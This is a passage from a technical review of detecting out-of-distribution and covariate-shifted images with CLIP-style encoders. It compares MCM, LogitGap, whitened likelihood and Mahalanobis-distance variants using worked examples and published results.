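In 2022, Ming, Cai and colleagues, in *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations*, dropped both the candidates and the decoder. Their score, maximum concept matching (MCM), is the highest softmax probability among the known classes. If $s_k$ is the cosine similarity between the image and the sentence for class k, then

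$$S_{\text{MCM}}(x)=\max_k\frac{e^{s_k/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{s_j/\tau}}$$

and a low value indicates an OOD image. The temperature τ controls how strongly the softmax favours the largest similarity. CLIP's own classifier multiplies similarities by α, which is about 100, and this corresponds to τ = 0.01. Ming and colleagues mostly used τ = 1.

The table shows how the score works with three classes and invented similarities. For the photograph of a dog at τ = 1, the score is $e^{0.30}/(e^{0.30}+e^{0.20}+e^{0.16})$ = 1.350/3.745 = 0.3605.

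| Image | Dog | Cat | Car | MCM, τ = 1 | MCM, τ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a dog | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.3605 | 1.000 |
| Pencil sketch of a dog | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.3605 | 1.000 |
| Very noisy photograph of a dog | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.3445 | 0.980 |
| Photograph of a boat | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.3367 | 0.665 |

At τ = 1 every score lies just above 1/3, the lowest possible value with three classes. This does no harm, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. It also makes the formula easier to interpret. For small u, $e^u$ is close to 1 + u, so

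$$S_{\text{MCM}}(x)\approx\frac1K\left(1+\frac{s_{\max}-\bar s}{\tau}\right)$$

where $\bar s$ is the average similarity over all K classes. MCM at τ = 1 therefore ranks images almost exactly by how far the best match exceeds the average match. Subtracting the average matters in practice. With the 1,000 ImageNet classes as the known classes, Ming and colleagues obtained an average AUROC of 0.836 and an FPR95 of 69% from the highest similarity alone, compared with 0.908 and 43% from MCM.

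Liang, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, compute the gap directly. They multiply the similarities by α to get logits, sort the logits from largest to smallest as $z_{(1)},z_{(2)},\dots$, and average the gaps between the largest and the next N − 1:

$$S_{\text{LogitGap}}(x)=\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j=2}^{N}\left(z_{(1)}-z_{(j)}\right)$$

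On CLIP ViT-B/16, the largest logit for ImageNet images averaged 30.8 and the others averaged 17.3. For images from the nature collection iNaturalist, whose classes were not on the list, the averages were 26.5 and 17.9, so the gap shrank from 13.5 to 8.6. With N = K, LogitGap is proportional to $s_{\max}-\bar s$ and ranks images almost the same way as MCM at τ = 1, so any large advantage over that version of MCM must come from a smaller N. With the top fifth of the ImageNet classes, LogitGap reached an average AUROC of 0.792 on three sets of images from new classes, versus 0.772 for MCM.

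Liang and colleagues argue that the softmax in MCM discards the absolute size of the logits. They give two images with logits (0.56, −0.98, −0.98) and (0.98, −0.63, −0.50), both with a highest probability of 0.70. But LogitGap with N = 3 is also the same for both, at 1.54. Neither score changes if all similarities rise or fall by the same amount, which is why the sketch and the photograph of the dog have the same MCM score in the table.

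### The 13-point gain over the Mahalanobis distance

Ming and colleagues report in their abstract that MCM beat a common image-only baseline by 13.1 points of AUROC on a hard task. The baseline was the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean, computed on embeddings from the same CLIP image encoder. The task used 10 ImageNet classes as reference data (ImageNet-10) and 20 similar classes as OOD data (ImageNet-20), so the detector had to tell wolves from dogs, for example. The table gives the AUROC for this comparison and three others.

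| Reference data | OOD data | Mahalanobis | MCM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-10 | ImageNet-20 | 0.856 | 0.987 |
| ImageNet-20 | ImageNet-10 | 0.899 | 0.981 |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | Four other collections | 0.731 | 0.908 |
| Waterbirds | Similar backgrounds with other objects | 0.996 | 0.984 |

The Mahalanobis distance did better only on Waterbirds, where the OOD images had the same kind of background as the reference images but showed something other than a bird, such as a boat. On ImageNet it scored almost 18 points lower. Ming and colleagues point out that the inverse covariance can be inaccurate when there are few images and many classes.

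These figures date from 2022, and the baseline was the ordinary distance, which was not the strongest available. The relative distance did much better in Adaloglou and colleagues' tests. All four comparisons concern new objects or classes, so they don't test whether either score would respond to a new scanner.

### Can class names reveal a change of style?

We should expect that they can't, because a sketch of a dog still matches "dog" much better than "cat". If the encoder is robust to style, the gap between the similarities stays about the same, and so does the score. In the invented example, sketching lowers every similarity by 0.02. The highest similarity falls by that amount, but MCM doesn't change because it depends only on the differences between similarities. In the very noisy photograph, the gap narrows because the noise hides what makes the animal a dog. If this argument is right,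 MCM responds to a covariate shift only to the extent that the shift makes the listed classes harder to tell apart.

Three sets of experiments are relevant here, but their definitions of OOD differ. *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models* (Noda, Miyai and colleagues, 2025) divides ImageNet's classes into a known and an unknown half, with closely related classes in opposite halves. For example, the dalmatian is known and the Great Pyrenees is unknown. The paper's ImageNet-FS-X benchmark adds newly collected photographs (ImageNet-V2), renditions such as illustrations and sculptures (ImageNet-R), and artificially corrupted images (ImageNet-C). These shifted images count as in-distribution if their class is known and as OOD if it is unknown.

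MCM's AUROC was 0.743 on the original images and 0.688 on the full benchmark. On the corrupted images alone, the AUROC of the CLIP-based methods was more than 20 points lower than on the originals. CLIP is therefore not robust enough to keep every change from affecting the class-name scores. In one case, adding noise to a photograph of a piano sharply lowered its score. Renditions had a smaller effect than corruption, as expected if the encoder handles a new style better than lost detail.

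The AUROC that fell by 20 points compares known with unknown classes when both are corrupted, so it does not measure how well MCM detects corruption. If corruption lowered every score by the same large amount, MCM would detect corruption very well, but this AUROC would not change. Measuring detection requires comparing corrupted and clean images from the same classes.

Liang and colleagues came closer to that comparison. They used ordinary ImageNet photographs as reference data and counted shifted images as OOD, even though their classes were familiar. The shifted images came from ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch, and ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that other researchers selected because a standard classifier misclassified them. But the detectors were not text-only, because Liang and colleagues tuned CLIP's text prompts on one or four labelled images per class, using two existing methods, CoOp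 and ID-Like, before applying LogitGap. The table shows the AUROC.

| Prompt tuning | Images per class | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoOp | 1 | 0.711 | 0.798 | 0.684 |
| CoOp | 4 | 0.719 | 0.806 | 0.692 |
| ID-Like | 1 | 0.773 | 0.900 | 0.761 |
| ID-Like | 4 | 0.712 | 0.863 | 0.668 |

All of these values are well above chance, so scores from class names carry some information about covariate shift. They aren't enough to flag single images reliably, since the average FPR95 was between 66% and 80%. The order of the columns also fits the argument. Sketches were the hardest to detect, although they look less like photographs than anything in ImageNet-A does. The ImageNet-A photographs, which were chosen for being difficult to classify, were the easiest.

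Increasing the images per class from one to four worsened ID-Like's detection on all three sets. Liang and colleagues suspect that the tuned model generalised better and so became overconfident on the shifted images. A robust encoder would hide a shift in the same way. Text-only scores may detect less than the table suggests. Noda and colleagues found that methods tuned on a few images were more sensitive to covariate shift than zero-shot ones, apparently because tuning ties the prompts to the style of those images.

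In *COOkeD*, Humblot-Renaux, Franchi and colleagues (2025) return to counting shifted images of known classes as in-distribution. When they added such images to the ImageNet test set, zero-shot CLIP's accuracy fell from 67% to 59%. Its AUROC for detecting new classes fell from 0.751 to 0.662 with NINCO as the OOD data, and from 0.885 to 0.819 with iNaturalist. The shifted images were harder to distinguish from images of new classes than the original test images were. An operator looking only for new classes would regard alarms on these shifted images as false.

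They also tested subjects that are poorly represented in CLIP's pretraining data, which they call zero-shot shift. Zero-shot CLIP had an AUROC of 0.725 when some categories of satellite image were the known classes and others from the same collection were the OOD data, and only 0.596 with close-up textures. A linear classifier trained on the same encoder's embeddings with labelled images reached 0.963 and 0.807. As with the breast-cancer patches that Bolluyt and Comaniciu studied, the embeddings contained information that using the class names alone did not reveal.

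Extra candidate names did not solve the problem. NegLabel, which builds on the candidate-label approach, adds words as dissimilar as possible from the known class names. It beat MCM on similar new classes with ImageNet as the reference data (0.732 against 0.689) but lost to it on satellite images (0.659 against 0.719) and textures (0.550 against 0.618). Humblot-Renaux and colleagues instead average the probabilities of zero-shot CLIP with those of two classifiers trained on labelled images, so their method no longer relies on text alone.

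A monitoring system should report changes from its normal data, which are not necessarily the images unfamiliar to CLIP. A hospital's tissue patches may match their class names poorly on every normal day, and a text-only score contains no record of what was normal. Noda and colleagues encountered this problem with wildlife photographs from automatic cameras, where "shifted" meant taken at new camera locations. The zero-shot methods separated known from unknown species better at the new locations than at the original ones, and zero-shot accuracy was also higher there (14.7% compared with 7.6%). CLIP had not been adapted to either group of cameras, so there was no reason to expect better results at the original locations.

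### What cancels when CLIP compares class names

CLIP's training objective gives a more general reason why these scores miss changes in appearance. Uchiyama, Yanagi and colleagues (2025), in *CLIP-like Model as a Foundational Density Ratio Estimator*, treat the similarity between an image and a text as an estimate of a ratio between two probability densities. Take a caption t and a batch of N images. One image comes from p(x|t), the distribution of images that carry this caption, and the others come from p(x), the distribution of all images in the pretraining data. By Bayes' rule, the probability that image i is the true match is

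$$P(i\text{ matches }t)=\frac{p(x_i\mid t)/p(x_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}p(x_j\mid t)/p(x_j)}$$

CLIP computes this probability as $e^{\alpha s(x_i,t)}/\sum_j e^{\alpha s(x_j,t)}$, where s(x, t) is the cosine similarity. The two expressions agree if

$$\frac{p(x\mid t)}{p(x)}=\frac{e^{\alpha s(x,t)}}{Z(t)}$$

where Z(t) depends on the caption but not on the image. A perfectly trained CLIP would therefore give an image and a caption a high similarity when the image is much more common with that caption than it is overall. Taking logarithms for the caption $t_k$ of class k gives

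$$\alpha s_k=\log p(x\mid t_k)-\log p(x)+\log Z(t_k)$$

The term −log p(x) is the same for every class, so it cancels at any temperature in MCM and LogitGap, which depend only on differences between similarities. A very unusual image can therefore get a high score if it is far more probable under one class description than under the others. Real models only approximate this ideal. Uchiyama and colleagues caution that the estimate assumes the ratio in the pretraining data also holds when the model is used, and that biases in those data and modelling errors can distort the estimate.

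The same equation suggests a text-only detector for shifts that an operator can name in advance. For two captions a and b,

$$\frac{p(x\mid a)}{p(x\mid b)}=e^{\alpha\left(s(x,a)-s(x,b)\right)}\,\frac{Z(b)}{Z(a)}$$

Suppose the two prompts are "a pencil sketch" and "a photograph", and CLIP's logit scale α is 100. If an image's similarity to the first prompt rises by 0.02 relative to its similarity to the second, the ratio of their softmax probabilities increases by a factor of e², or about 7.4. The detector would compare styles instead of objects, so a strong match to "dog" would no longer hide a change from photographs to sketches.

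Uchiyama and colleagues used the ratio $p_{\text{new}}(x)/p_{\text{train}}(x)$ to weight training images. Under covariate shift, the expected loss on the training images, weighted this way, equals the expected loss on the new images. They used a caption such as "A photo of pets" to represent the new distribution, which makes the weight proportional to $e^{\alpha s}$, and trained a new CLIP model with these weights. They had to lower α from almost 100 to 10 to avoid numerical overflow. Midway through training, the weighted model was 2 to 8 points more accurate at recognising pet breeds than an unweighted one.

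This result supports the ratio as a measure of subject matter. It is weaker evidence that the ratio can detect a new scanner, which may alter colour balance and sharpness in ways that captions seldom mention. The operator would also have to describe each fault in advance, which is not possible for unexpected faults.

### How typical an image is in general

*Whitened CLIP as a Likelihood Surrogate of Images and Captions* (Roy Betser, Meir Yossef Levi and Guy Gilboa, 2025) estimates the overall density p(x), which cancels in MCM. It takes the mean and covariance from a general image collection, whitens new embeddings with them, and treats the result as a draw from a standard Gaussian. Ranking images by this likelihood is the same as ranking them by the class-free Mahalanobis distance, with everyday images in place of the operator's own. The general statistics need to be computed only once,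 and any operator can then use them without supplying reference images or class names. The likelihood is only approximate because CLIP embeddings are not exactly Gaussian.

The score measures how typical an image is in general. Uchiyama and colleagues compared it with two measures of how unusual an image is. Its correlation with the first, the squared Euclidean distance from the average image embedding, was −0.63, so images far from the average tended to get a low likelihood, although whitening changed the ranking considerably. The second measure estimates how strongly an image alters the distribution of captions, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the captions that fit the image and captions in general. Its correlation with the score was only −0.35. An image can therefore be visually unusual without narrowing down its caption much, or look fairly ordinary and still fit a very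 specific caption.

Typicality and distance from one operator's data are different measures. Suppose embeddings have two dimensions, and the general collection has mean (0, 0) and a standard deviation of 1 in each direction. A hospital's patches cluster around (6, 0), with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each direction. The table shows how two hypothetical new scanners would shift the average patch.

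| Scanner | Average patch | Squared distance from the general mean | Squared distance from the hospital's mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | (6, 0) | 36 | 0 |
| New, first model | (4.8, 3.6) | 36 | 1,440 |
| New, second model | (5, 0) | 25 | 100 |

In the first model, switching scanners moves the average patch by 38 of the hospital's own standard deviations without changing its typicality. In the second, the switch makes the patches more typical, so an alarm for unusual images would be less likely to sound afterward. Even under the old scanner, every patch is six standard deviations from the general mean, so an alarm set for everyday photographs would sound constantly.

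The hospital could instead record how typical its patches usually are and watch for changes in either direction. That would detect the second model but still miss the first, and it would require images from before the switch.

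## Why does the distance work on some encoders and fail on others?

An operator who has reference images can measure distance from the mean of those images instead of a general mean, but how well this works depends on the encoder. Janiak and colleagues fitted the same Mahalanobis distance to ImageNet embeddings from 22 image encoders and tested it on five collections of images from new classes. The average FPR95 was 25% with the best encoder and 56% with the worst. Since the formula was the same, the difference has to come from how each encoder arranges its embeddings.

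### The shape of CLIP embeddings

*The Double-Ellipsoid Geometry of CLIP* describes CLIP ViT-B/32 embeddings of 5,000 COCO photographs and their captions, before CLIP rescales them to length one. Images and captions occupy such separate regions that a linear classifier could tell every image from every caption using only two of the 512 coordinates. This rules out using class-name embeddings as the class means in place of reference images. Every image, normal or shifted, would lie far from every class mean because images lie far from captions.

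Neither region is centred on the origin. The mean image embedding is 0.94 times as long as the typical deviation from it, so any two image embeddings share a large component. The average cosine similarity between unrelated images should therefore be about 0.94²/(1 + 0.94²) = 0.47, whereas it would be zero if the embeddings were spread evenly around the origin.

Levi and Gilboa, who wrote the paper, attribute the offset to how CLIP is trained. A training batch often contains several images that fit the same caption, but the loss treats all except one as wrong. Placing common scenes near the mean softens the contrast between them and reduces this penalty. To test this explanation, they moved all the image embeddings towards or away from the origin and recomputed the loss, which was lowest near the original positions. As a result of the offset, embeddings of common scenes tend to point in nearly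 the same direction as the mean, while those of unusual scenes point further away from it, even when nothing is wrong with the camera.

The image embeddings also form a hollow shell around their mean. Their Euclidean distance from it averaged 7.59 with a standard deviation of 0.44, and none lay near it. An embedding near the mean would therefore be unusual, yet its class-free Mahalanobis distance would be close to zero, so an operator should investigate unusually low distances as well as high ones.

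Finally, the embeddings vary much more in some directions than in others. When Tamang and colleagues analysed CLIP ViT-B/16 on four variants of ImageNet, a single direction accounted for 56% to 65% of the total variance, and fewer than 20 of the 512 directions accounted for about 80%.

These figures probably overstate the unevenness that matters here. They appear to come from the average of $zz^\top$ without subtracting the mean. If so, much of the leading direction is the shared mean, which the Mahalanobis distance subtracts. Suppose the leading direction holds 60% of the total and consists entirely of the mean. About half of the remaining 40% would lie in the next 19 directions and half in the other 492, so each of the 19 would still have, on average, 26 times the variance of each of the 492.

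### Small variances can hide a shift or reveal it

Whitening removes this imbalance, so each direction adds 1, on average, to the squared distance of a reference image. In the example above, the 492 low-variance directions account for half of the variance around the mean but 96% of an ordinary image's score.

The Mahalanobis distance divides by the variance along each direction, so it gives more weight to directions in which normal images vary little. If a new scanner moves embeddings along those directions, this weighting exposes the change. But with a small reference set, dividing by small variances also amplifies estimation error. Even a perfectly estimated direction can be useless, because normal and shifted images may vary along it by the same amount.

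For example, suppose normal embeddings are Gaussian with an exactly known covariance, and a shift adds 50 to the average squared distance, spread over ten low-variance directions. The table compares three scores.

| Directions included in the score | Average for normal images | Standard deviation | Added by the shift | Shift in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the ten that move | 10 | 4.5 | 50 | 11.2 |
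| All 512 | 512 | 32 | 50 | 1.6 |
| The 300 with the most variance, none of which move | 300 | 24.5 | 0 | 0 |

A score over the right ten directions would catch almost every shifted image. Adding 502 uninformative directions makes the shift hard to detect in a single image, even with no estimation error. Keeping only the directions with the most variance removes the shift completely. An operator who has never seen the new scanner's images cannot know which ten to choose.

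Tamang and colleagues compared covariance-aware scoring with cosine similarity in a simulated classification task with 64 dimensions, 20 classes and 40 training points per class. They varied the ratio of the largest variance to the smallest from 1 to 1,000. At a ratio of 1, the variances were equal, so there was nothing to correct and no gain. As the ratio increased, the gain grew, levelled off and then shrank, which they attribute to unreliable estimates in the low-variance directions.

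Their method limits this error by adding a ridge γI before inverting. They prove that if the estimated matrix is wrong by at most ε, the inverse is wrong by at most ε/γ². On EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, CLIP ViT-B/16 classified 56.0% of images correctly with the uncorrected cosine score, 56.4% with γ = 0.01, 62.0% with γ = 10 and 59.7% with γ = 100. The best γ for detecting distribution shift could be different.

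### Results from 22 encoders

Janiak and colleagues estimated the class means and shared covariance from the training set of ImageNet-1K, the standard version with 1,000 classes. They used ImageNet validation images as the normal test data. The five OOD datasets were NINCO, iNaturalist, SSB-Hard, OpenImages-O and Textures. The table gives the average FPR95 over these five for some of the encoders, including two CLIP models. ImageNet-21k and ImageNet-12k are larger and have many more classes.

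| Encoder | Training data, in order | Distance to nearest class | Relative distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L | ImageNet-21k, ImageNet-1K | 25.3% | 26.9% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | Captioned images, ImageNet-12k, ImageNet-1K | 29.7% | 29.2% |
| DINOv2 ViT-B/14 | Images without labels | 33.8% | 41.4% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | Captioned images, ImageNet-1K | 40.2% | 40.3% |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet-21k | 53.2% | 39.8% |
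| EVA-02 ViT-B/14 | ImageNet-21k | 56.5% | 36.7% |

The relative distance helped most with encoders that had been trained on a large collection but not on ImageNet-1K itself. It cut EVA-02's error by almost 20 points. But it made results worse with DINOv2, so it isn't a safe default either.

Classification accuracy was a poor guide to detection. The CLIP ViT-B/16 in the table classified 84.7% of ImageNet images correctly, compared with 78.5% for a ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet-21k and then ImageNet-1K. The less accurate model was better at detection, with an FPR95 of 35.7%.

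To find out which directions helped the distance separate OOD images from normal ones, Janiak and colleagues ordered the directions from most to least variance. For each direction, they measured how much more it added to the squared distance of OOD images than to that of normal images. They then recomputed FPR95 with only the first K directions, and again with only the last K, for increasing values of K.

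Some encoders came close to their best result with only a few directions, while others needed most of the 768. For the ViT-B/16 trained only on ImageNet-21k, most of the useful signal was in the half of the directions with the lowest variance. This is direct evidence that low-variance directions can carry signal and not just noise, at least for detecting new classes.

A large average difference between OOD and normal images did not guarantee good detection. One version of the BEiTv2 encoder had larger average differences than another in many directions but detected OOD images no better. A few extreme images can produce a large average difference. If one OOD image in ten scored 100 higher than normal images and the other nine scored the same as normal images, the average difference would be 10, but a detector would miss nearly all of the nine.

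Janiak and colleagues also split the squared distance into two factors. Let δ be the image's deviation from the class mean, and let $p_j$ be the share of its squared length that lies along direction $v_j$. Then

$$D^2=\lVert\delta\rVert^2\,W,\qquad W=\sum_{j=1}^{d}\frac{p_j}{\lambda_j}$$

The factor W depends only on the direction of the deviation. Suppose there are two directions, with variances 1 and 0.01, and two images that both lie one unit from the mean. If the first image has 1% of its squared deviation in the low-variance direction, its score is 0.99/1 + 0.01/0.01 = 1.99. If the second has 10% there, its score is 0.90/1 + 0.10/0.01 = 10.9. This small difference in direction makes the second score more than five times the first. When ordinary images differ in this way, their scores spread out and overlap with those of OOD images.

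### Predicting performance from the reference set

Janiak and colleagues propose a way to predict whether the distance will work on an encoder before any shift occurs, using only labelled reference images. Their predictor is the product of the local intrinsic dimension m and the steepness |s| of the within-class spectrum (the eigenvalues of Σ in decreasing order).

The local intrinsic dimension estimates how many independent directions the embeddings fill in a small neighbourhood. If $r_j$ is the distance from an embedding to its j-th nearest neighbour, the estimate from k neighbours is

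$$m=-\left[\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}\log\frac{r_j}{r_k}\right]^{-1}$$

The formula works because, in $m$ dimensions, the number of neighbours within distance $r$ grows like $r^m$. In two dimensions, half the neighbours lie within 71% of the distance to the farthest. In 20 dimensions, that figure rises to 97% because almost all the volume is near the edge. Neighbours at nearly equal distances therefore indicate a high dimension. Janiak and colleagues used 50 neighbours and averaged the estimate over the dataset.

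Steepness is measured as the slope of a straight line fitted to the logarithms of the eigenvalues, sorted from largest to smallest. A slope of −0.01 means that each eigenvalue is about 1% smaller than the one before. Over 512 directions, the largest would then be about 166 times the smallest. With a slope of −0.02, the ratio would be about 27,000, and the Mahalanobis distance would give the direction with the smallest eigenvalue about 27,000 times as much weight as the direction with the largest.

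Across the encoders, a lower m|s| went with a lower FPR95 for both the ordinary and the relative distance. This fits the amplification argument, since a flatter spectrum leads to less extreme weights. The paper's explanation is that m and |s| compensate for each other. If embeddings can vary in only a few directions, detection requires compact classes. With more directions, an OOD image has more ways to stand out, so looser classes are enough. This explains why the factors trade off, but not why a lower product should be better.

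The relationship is also less clear within a single encoder. When Janiak and colleagues varied the scaling of the embeddings, they usually chose the setting with the highest product m|s|, not the lowest. They acknowledge that a correlation between encoders need not hold within one. As a link between the two, they considered how much normal images' scores vary, measured by the variance of log D², and approximated this variance using m and the shape of the spectrum. As the scaling changed, the approximation had a median rank correlation of 0.54 with the true variance, but this correlation varied widely between encoders (interquartile range 0.67). The product is better treated as a way to compare encoders for detecting new classes than as an explanation of why the distance works.

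### How far the results apply to unmodified CLIP

All three CLIP encoders in the study were pretrained on LAION-2B, a public collection of captioned images, and then fine-tuned on ImageNet labels. Janiak and colleagues found that fine-tuning generally moved class means apart while preserving the spread within classes, which favours a distance to the nearest class.

Bolluyt and Comaniciu tested unmodified CLIP-style models with ImageNet as the reference set and the same five OOD collections. They grouped SSB-Hard and NINCO as near-OOD (similar to ImageNet) and the other three as far-OOD. The table shows the FPR95 of the ordinary Mahalanobis distance in both studies, averaged within each group. SigLIP2 and MetaCLIP2 are later CLIP-style models. All four encoders are base-sized with 16-pixel patches.

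| Encoder | Further training on ImageNet | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP trained on LAION-2B | Yes | 63.4% | 24.8% |
| OpenAI's CLIP | No | 80.2% | 48.6% |
| SigLIP2 | No | 74.1% | 31.2% |
| MetaCLIP2 | No | 67.3% | 36.7% |

The unmodified encoders did worse in every comparison. The models also differed in their captioned training images, so the table does not isolate the effect of the ImageNet training. Still, these results are a good reason not to expect an FPR95 of 40% from CLIP as OpenAI released it.

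The five OOD collections also consist of new classes. A new species and a new scanner may move embeddings in different directions, and an encoder that separates species well could have learned to ignore the scanner. The results are therefore weak evidence of how unmodified CLIP handles covariate shift. They are more useful for comparing corrections to the distance, because each one changes the embeddings or the covariance in a way an operator can repeat on any encoder.

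### Scaling every embedding to length one

Müller and Hein's Mahalanobis++ rescales every embedding, reference or new, to length one, so only an embedding's direction affects its score.

An embedding's length affects the ordinary Mahalanobis distance because it magnifies differences in direction. Suppose two embeddings of lengths 8 and 12 both point 0.1 radians away from the class mean. They deviate sideways by about 0.8 and 1.2, so the longer one adds 2.25 times as much to the squared distance. After scaling to unit length, both deviate by about 0.1 and add the same amount. Differences in length also inflate the covariance, which can hide real changes in direction.

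Janiak and colleagues reduced the average FPR95 over 21 encoders from 40.4% to 37.6% by scaling embeddings to length one. One version of BEiTv2 improved from 43.6% to 29.8%, and all three CLIP encoders also improved. But the ViT-L that had the best result without scaling worsened from 25.3% to 28.2%.

Another argument for the correction applies to CLIP. Its zero-shot classifier uses cosine similarity, which ignores length, so a change in length alone cannot affect a prediction. An operator who monitors CLIP with its own embeddings might not want an alarm for such a change. But length can carry information. *The Double-Ellipsoid Geometry of CLIP* reports that the longest caption embeddings in COCO belonged to odd captions such as "I am not sure what this image is". That finding concerns captions, but if a new scanner changes the length of image embeddings, scaling them to length one would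 erase that evidence.

### Adjusting the scaling

Janiak and colleagues generalise this correction with an adjustable exponent β:

$$\phi_\beta(z)=\frac{z}{\lVert z\rVert^{\beta}}$$

The direction stays the same, and the length becomes $\lVert z\rVert^{1-\beta}$. With β = 0 nothing changes, and with β = 1 every embedding has length one. The table shows the effect on embeddings of length 8 and 12.

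| β | New lengths | Ratio of longer to shorter original |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 64 and 144 | 2.25 |
| 0 | 8 and 12 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 2.83 and 3.46 | 1.22 |
| 1 | 1 and 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.125 and 0.083 | 0.67 |

Values of β between 0 and 1 reduce differences in length without removing them. Negative values exaggerate the differences, and values above 1 reverse the order. The best β in their tests varied widely between encoders and between OOD collections, and was sometimes negative.

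An operator has no OOD images with which to choose β, so Janiak and colleagues choose it from the reference data in four steps.

1. Rescale held-out reference embeddings with each β from −2 to 2, in steps of 0.25.
2. Compute the product m|s| for each β.
3. Average the products at the two ends, β = −2 and β = 2.
4. Of the 15 values in between, choose the β whose product is farthest from that average.

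The last step is to find the most prominent peak or trough of the curve. The operator then recomputes the means and covariance from the embeddings rescaled with the chosen β. The table compares average FPR95 over the five OOD collections for the ordinary distance, scaling to length one, and scaling with the chosen β.

| Encoder | β = 0 | β = 1 | Chosen β |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16, further trained on ImageNet-1K | 40.2% | 38.2% | 37.6% |
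| CLIP ViT-B/16, further trained on ImageNet-12k, then ImageNet-1K | 33.5% | 27.8% | 26.4% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, further trained on ImageNet-12k, then ImageNet-1K | 29.7% | 27.1% | 26.7% |
| ViT-L, ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet-1K | 25.3% | 28.2% | 25.3% |
| EVA-02-L, ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet-1K | 37.0% | 37.8% | 40.2% |
| Average of 21 encoders | 40.4% | 37.6% | 37.2% |

Most of the average gain came from scaling to length one, and choosing β added only 0.4 points. Choosing β mainly helped by avoiding some of the harm caused by fixing β = 1, as with ViT-L. But it failed in some cases, such as EVA-02-L, which did best without scaling and worst with the chosen β. Scaling mattered less for the relative distance, with averages of 38.3%, 37.5% and 37.3%.

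An operator should check whether the software returns CLIP's embeddings before or after the final rescaling, because programs differ. Rescaled embeddings have length one, so changing β has no effect on them.

### Dropping the directions with the least variance

Scaling changes the lengths of embeddings, but the distance still gives large weights to low-variance directions. Bolluyt and Comaniciu remove those directions in their Reduced-rank Mahalanobis Distance (ReMaD). They reason that a specialised dataset uses only part of what a general encoder can represent, so the unused directions contribute mostly noise.

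The method has four steps.

1. Compute the shared covariance Σ and sort its eigenvalues so that $\lambda_1$ is the largest.
2. Find the smallest number of directions that together hold at least 95% of the total variance.
3. If the last eigenvalue in that group is below 1% of $\lambda_1$, add directions until the total reaches 99%. Otherwise, stop at 95%.
4. Compute the distance using only the q directions that remain:

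$$D_{k,q}^2(z)=\sum_{j=1}^{q}\frac{\left(v_j^\top(z-\mu_k)\right)^2}{\lambda_j}$$

The operator doesn't tune the percentages on any data. ReMaD sets the weight of a low-variance direction to zero, whereas shrinkage limits it.

If each eigenvalue is the same fraction of the one before, as in the straight-line fit of Janiak and colleagues, the last eigenvalue needed to reach 95% of the variance is more than 5% of the largest, however steep the line. The rule therefore stops at 95%. With 512 directions and a slope of −0.01, it keeps 289. The other 223 hold only 5% of the variance but account for 44% of an ordinary image's squared distance, so dropping them could remove a lot of noise or a lot of signal.

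Bolluyt and Comaniciu tested ReMaD on three CLIP-style models without further training. Their reference sets included ImageNet and breast-cancer patches from MIDOG, a pathology collection that covers several domains. For MIDOG, the near-OOD images came from seven other parts of the collection, and the far-OOD images from two cytology datasets, which show individual cells instead of tissue. The table gives the AUROC for Euclidean distance, ordinary Mahalanobis distance and ReMaD, in that order.

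| Reference set | Model | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | CLIP | 0.599, 0.640, 0.658 | 0.500, 0.774, 0.825 |
| ImageNet | SigLIP2 | 0.563, 0.706, 0.736 | 0.652, 0.856, 0.905 |
| ImageNet | MetaCLIP2 | 0.698, 0.739, 0.759 | 0.780, 0.828, 0.906 |
| MIDOG | CLIP | 0.600, 0.881, 0.887 | 0.749, 1.000, 1.000 |
| MIDOG | SigLIP2 | 0.758, 0.808, 0.818 | 0.574, 0.994, 0.996 |
| MIDOG | MetaCLIP2 | 0.747, 0.878, 0.881 | 1.000, 1.000, 1.000 |

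Across ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, ReMaD had a higher AUROC than ordinary Mahalanobis distance in 22 of 24 comparisons, tied in one and lost in one. The gains were between 0.017 and 0.078 on ImageNet but never much above 0.01 on the other two datasets.

On MIDOG, nearly all of the improvement over Euclidean distance came from using the covariance. With CLIP, the ordinary Mahalanobis distance raised the near-OOD AUROC from 0.600 to 0.881, and dropping directions added only 0.006. Euclidean distance depends mostly on the directions with the most variance, so much of the signal must have been in the others. Even with ReMaD, the FPR95 on near-OOD patches was 30% for CLIP, 43% for SigLIP2 and 29% for MetaCLIP2, and the MetaCLIP2 figure was slightly worse than without ReMaD. Patches from other parts of MIDOG may differ from the reference patches in both subject and appearance, so these figures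 do not isolate the effect of a new scanner.

The larger gains on ImageNet are more likely to come from dropping directions in which normal and OOD images vary similarly than from removing estimation noise. Such directions dilute the signal, as in the earlier example with 512 directions, and more reference images would not solve that problem. Estimation noise should be small on ImageNet because its 1.28 million training images are enough to estimate a covariance of this size very accurately.

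Dropping low-variance directions is also risky on some encoders. Janiak and colleagues found that most of the useful signal in the ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet-21k came from low-variance directions, some of which ReMaD would probably discard. Bolluyt and Comaniciu did not test that encoder. They also did not compare ReMaD with scaling to length one, so it's unclear whether using both corrections would work better than using either alone.

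An operator can keep the low-variance directions but monitor them separately. For a given class mean, the squared distance is a sum over directions, so the same calculation gives one total for the q directions that ReMaD keeps and another for the rest. A new scanner that moved embeddings only along the directions ReMaD drops would raise the second total. But an alarm on each total will produce more false alarms than a single alarm unless the operator makes each threshold stricter.

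## How well does the distance pick out covariate-shifted images?

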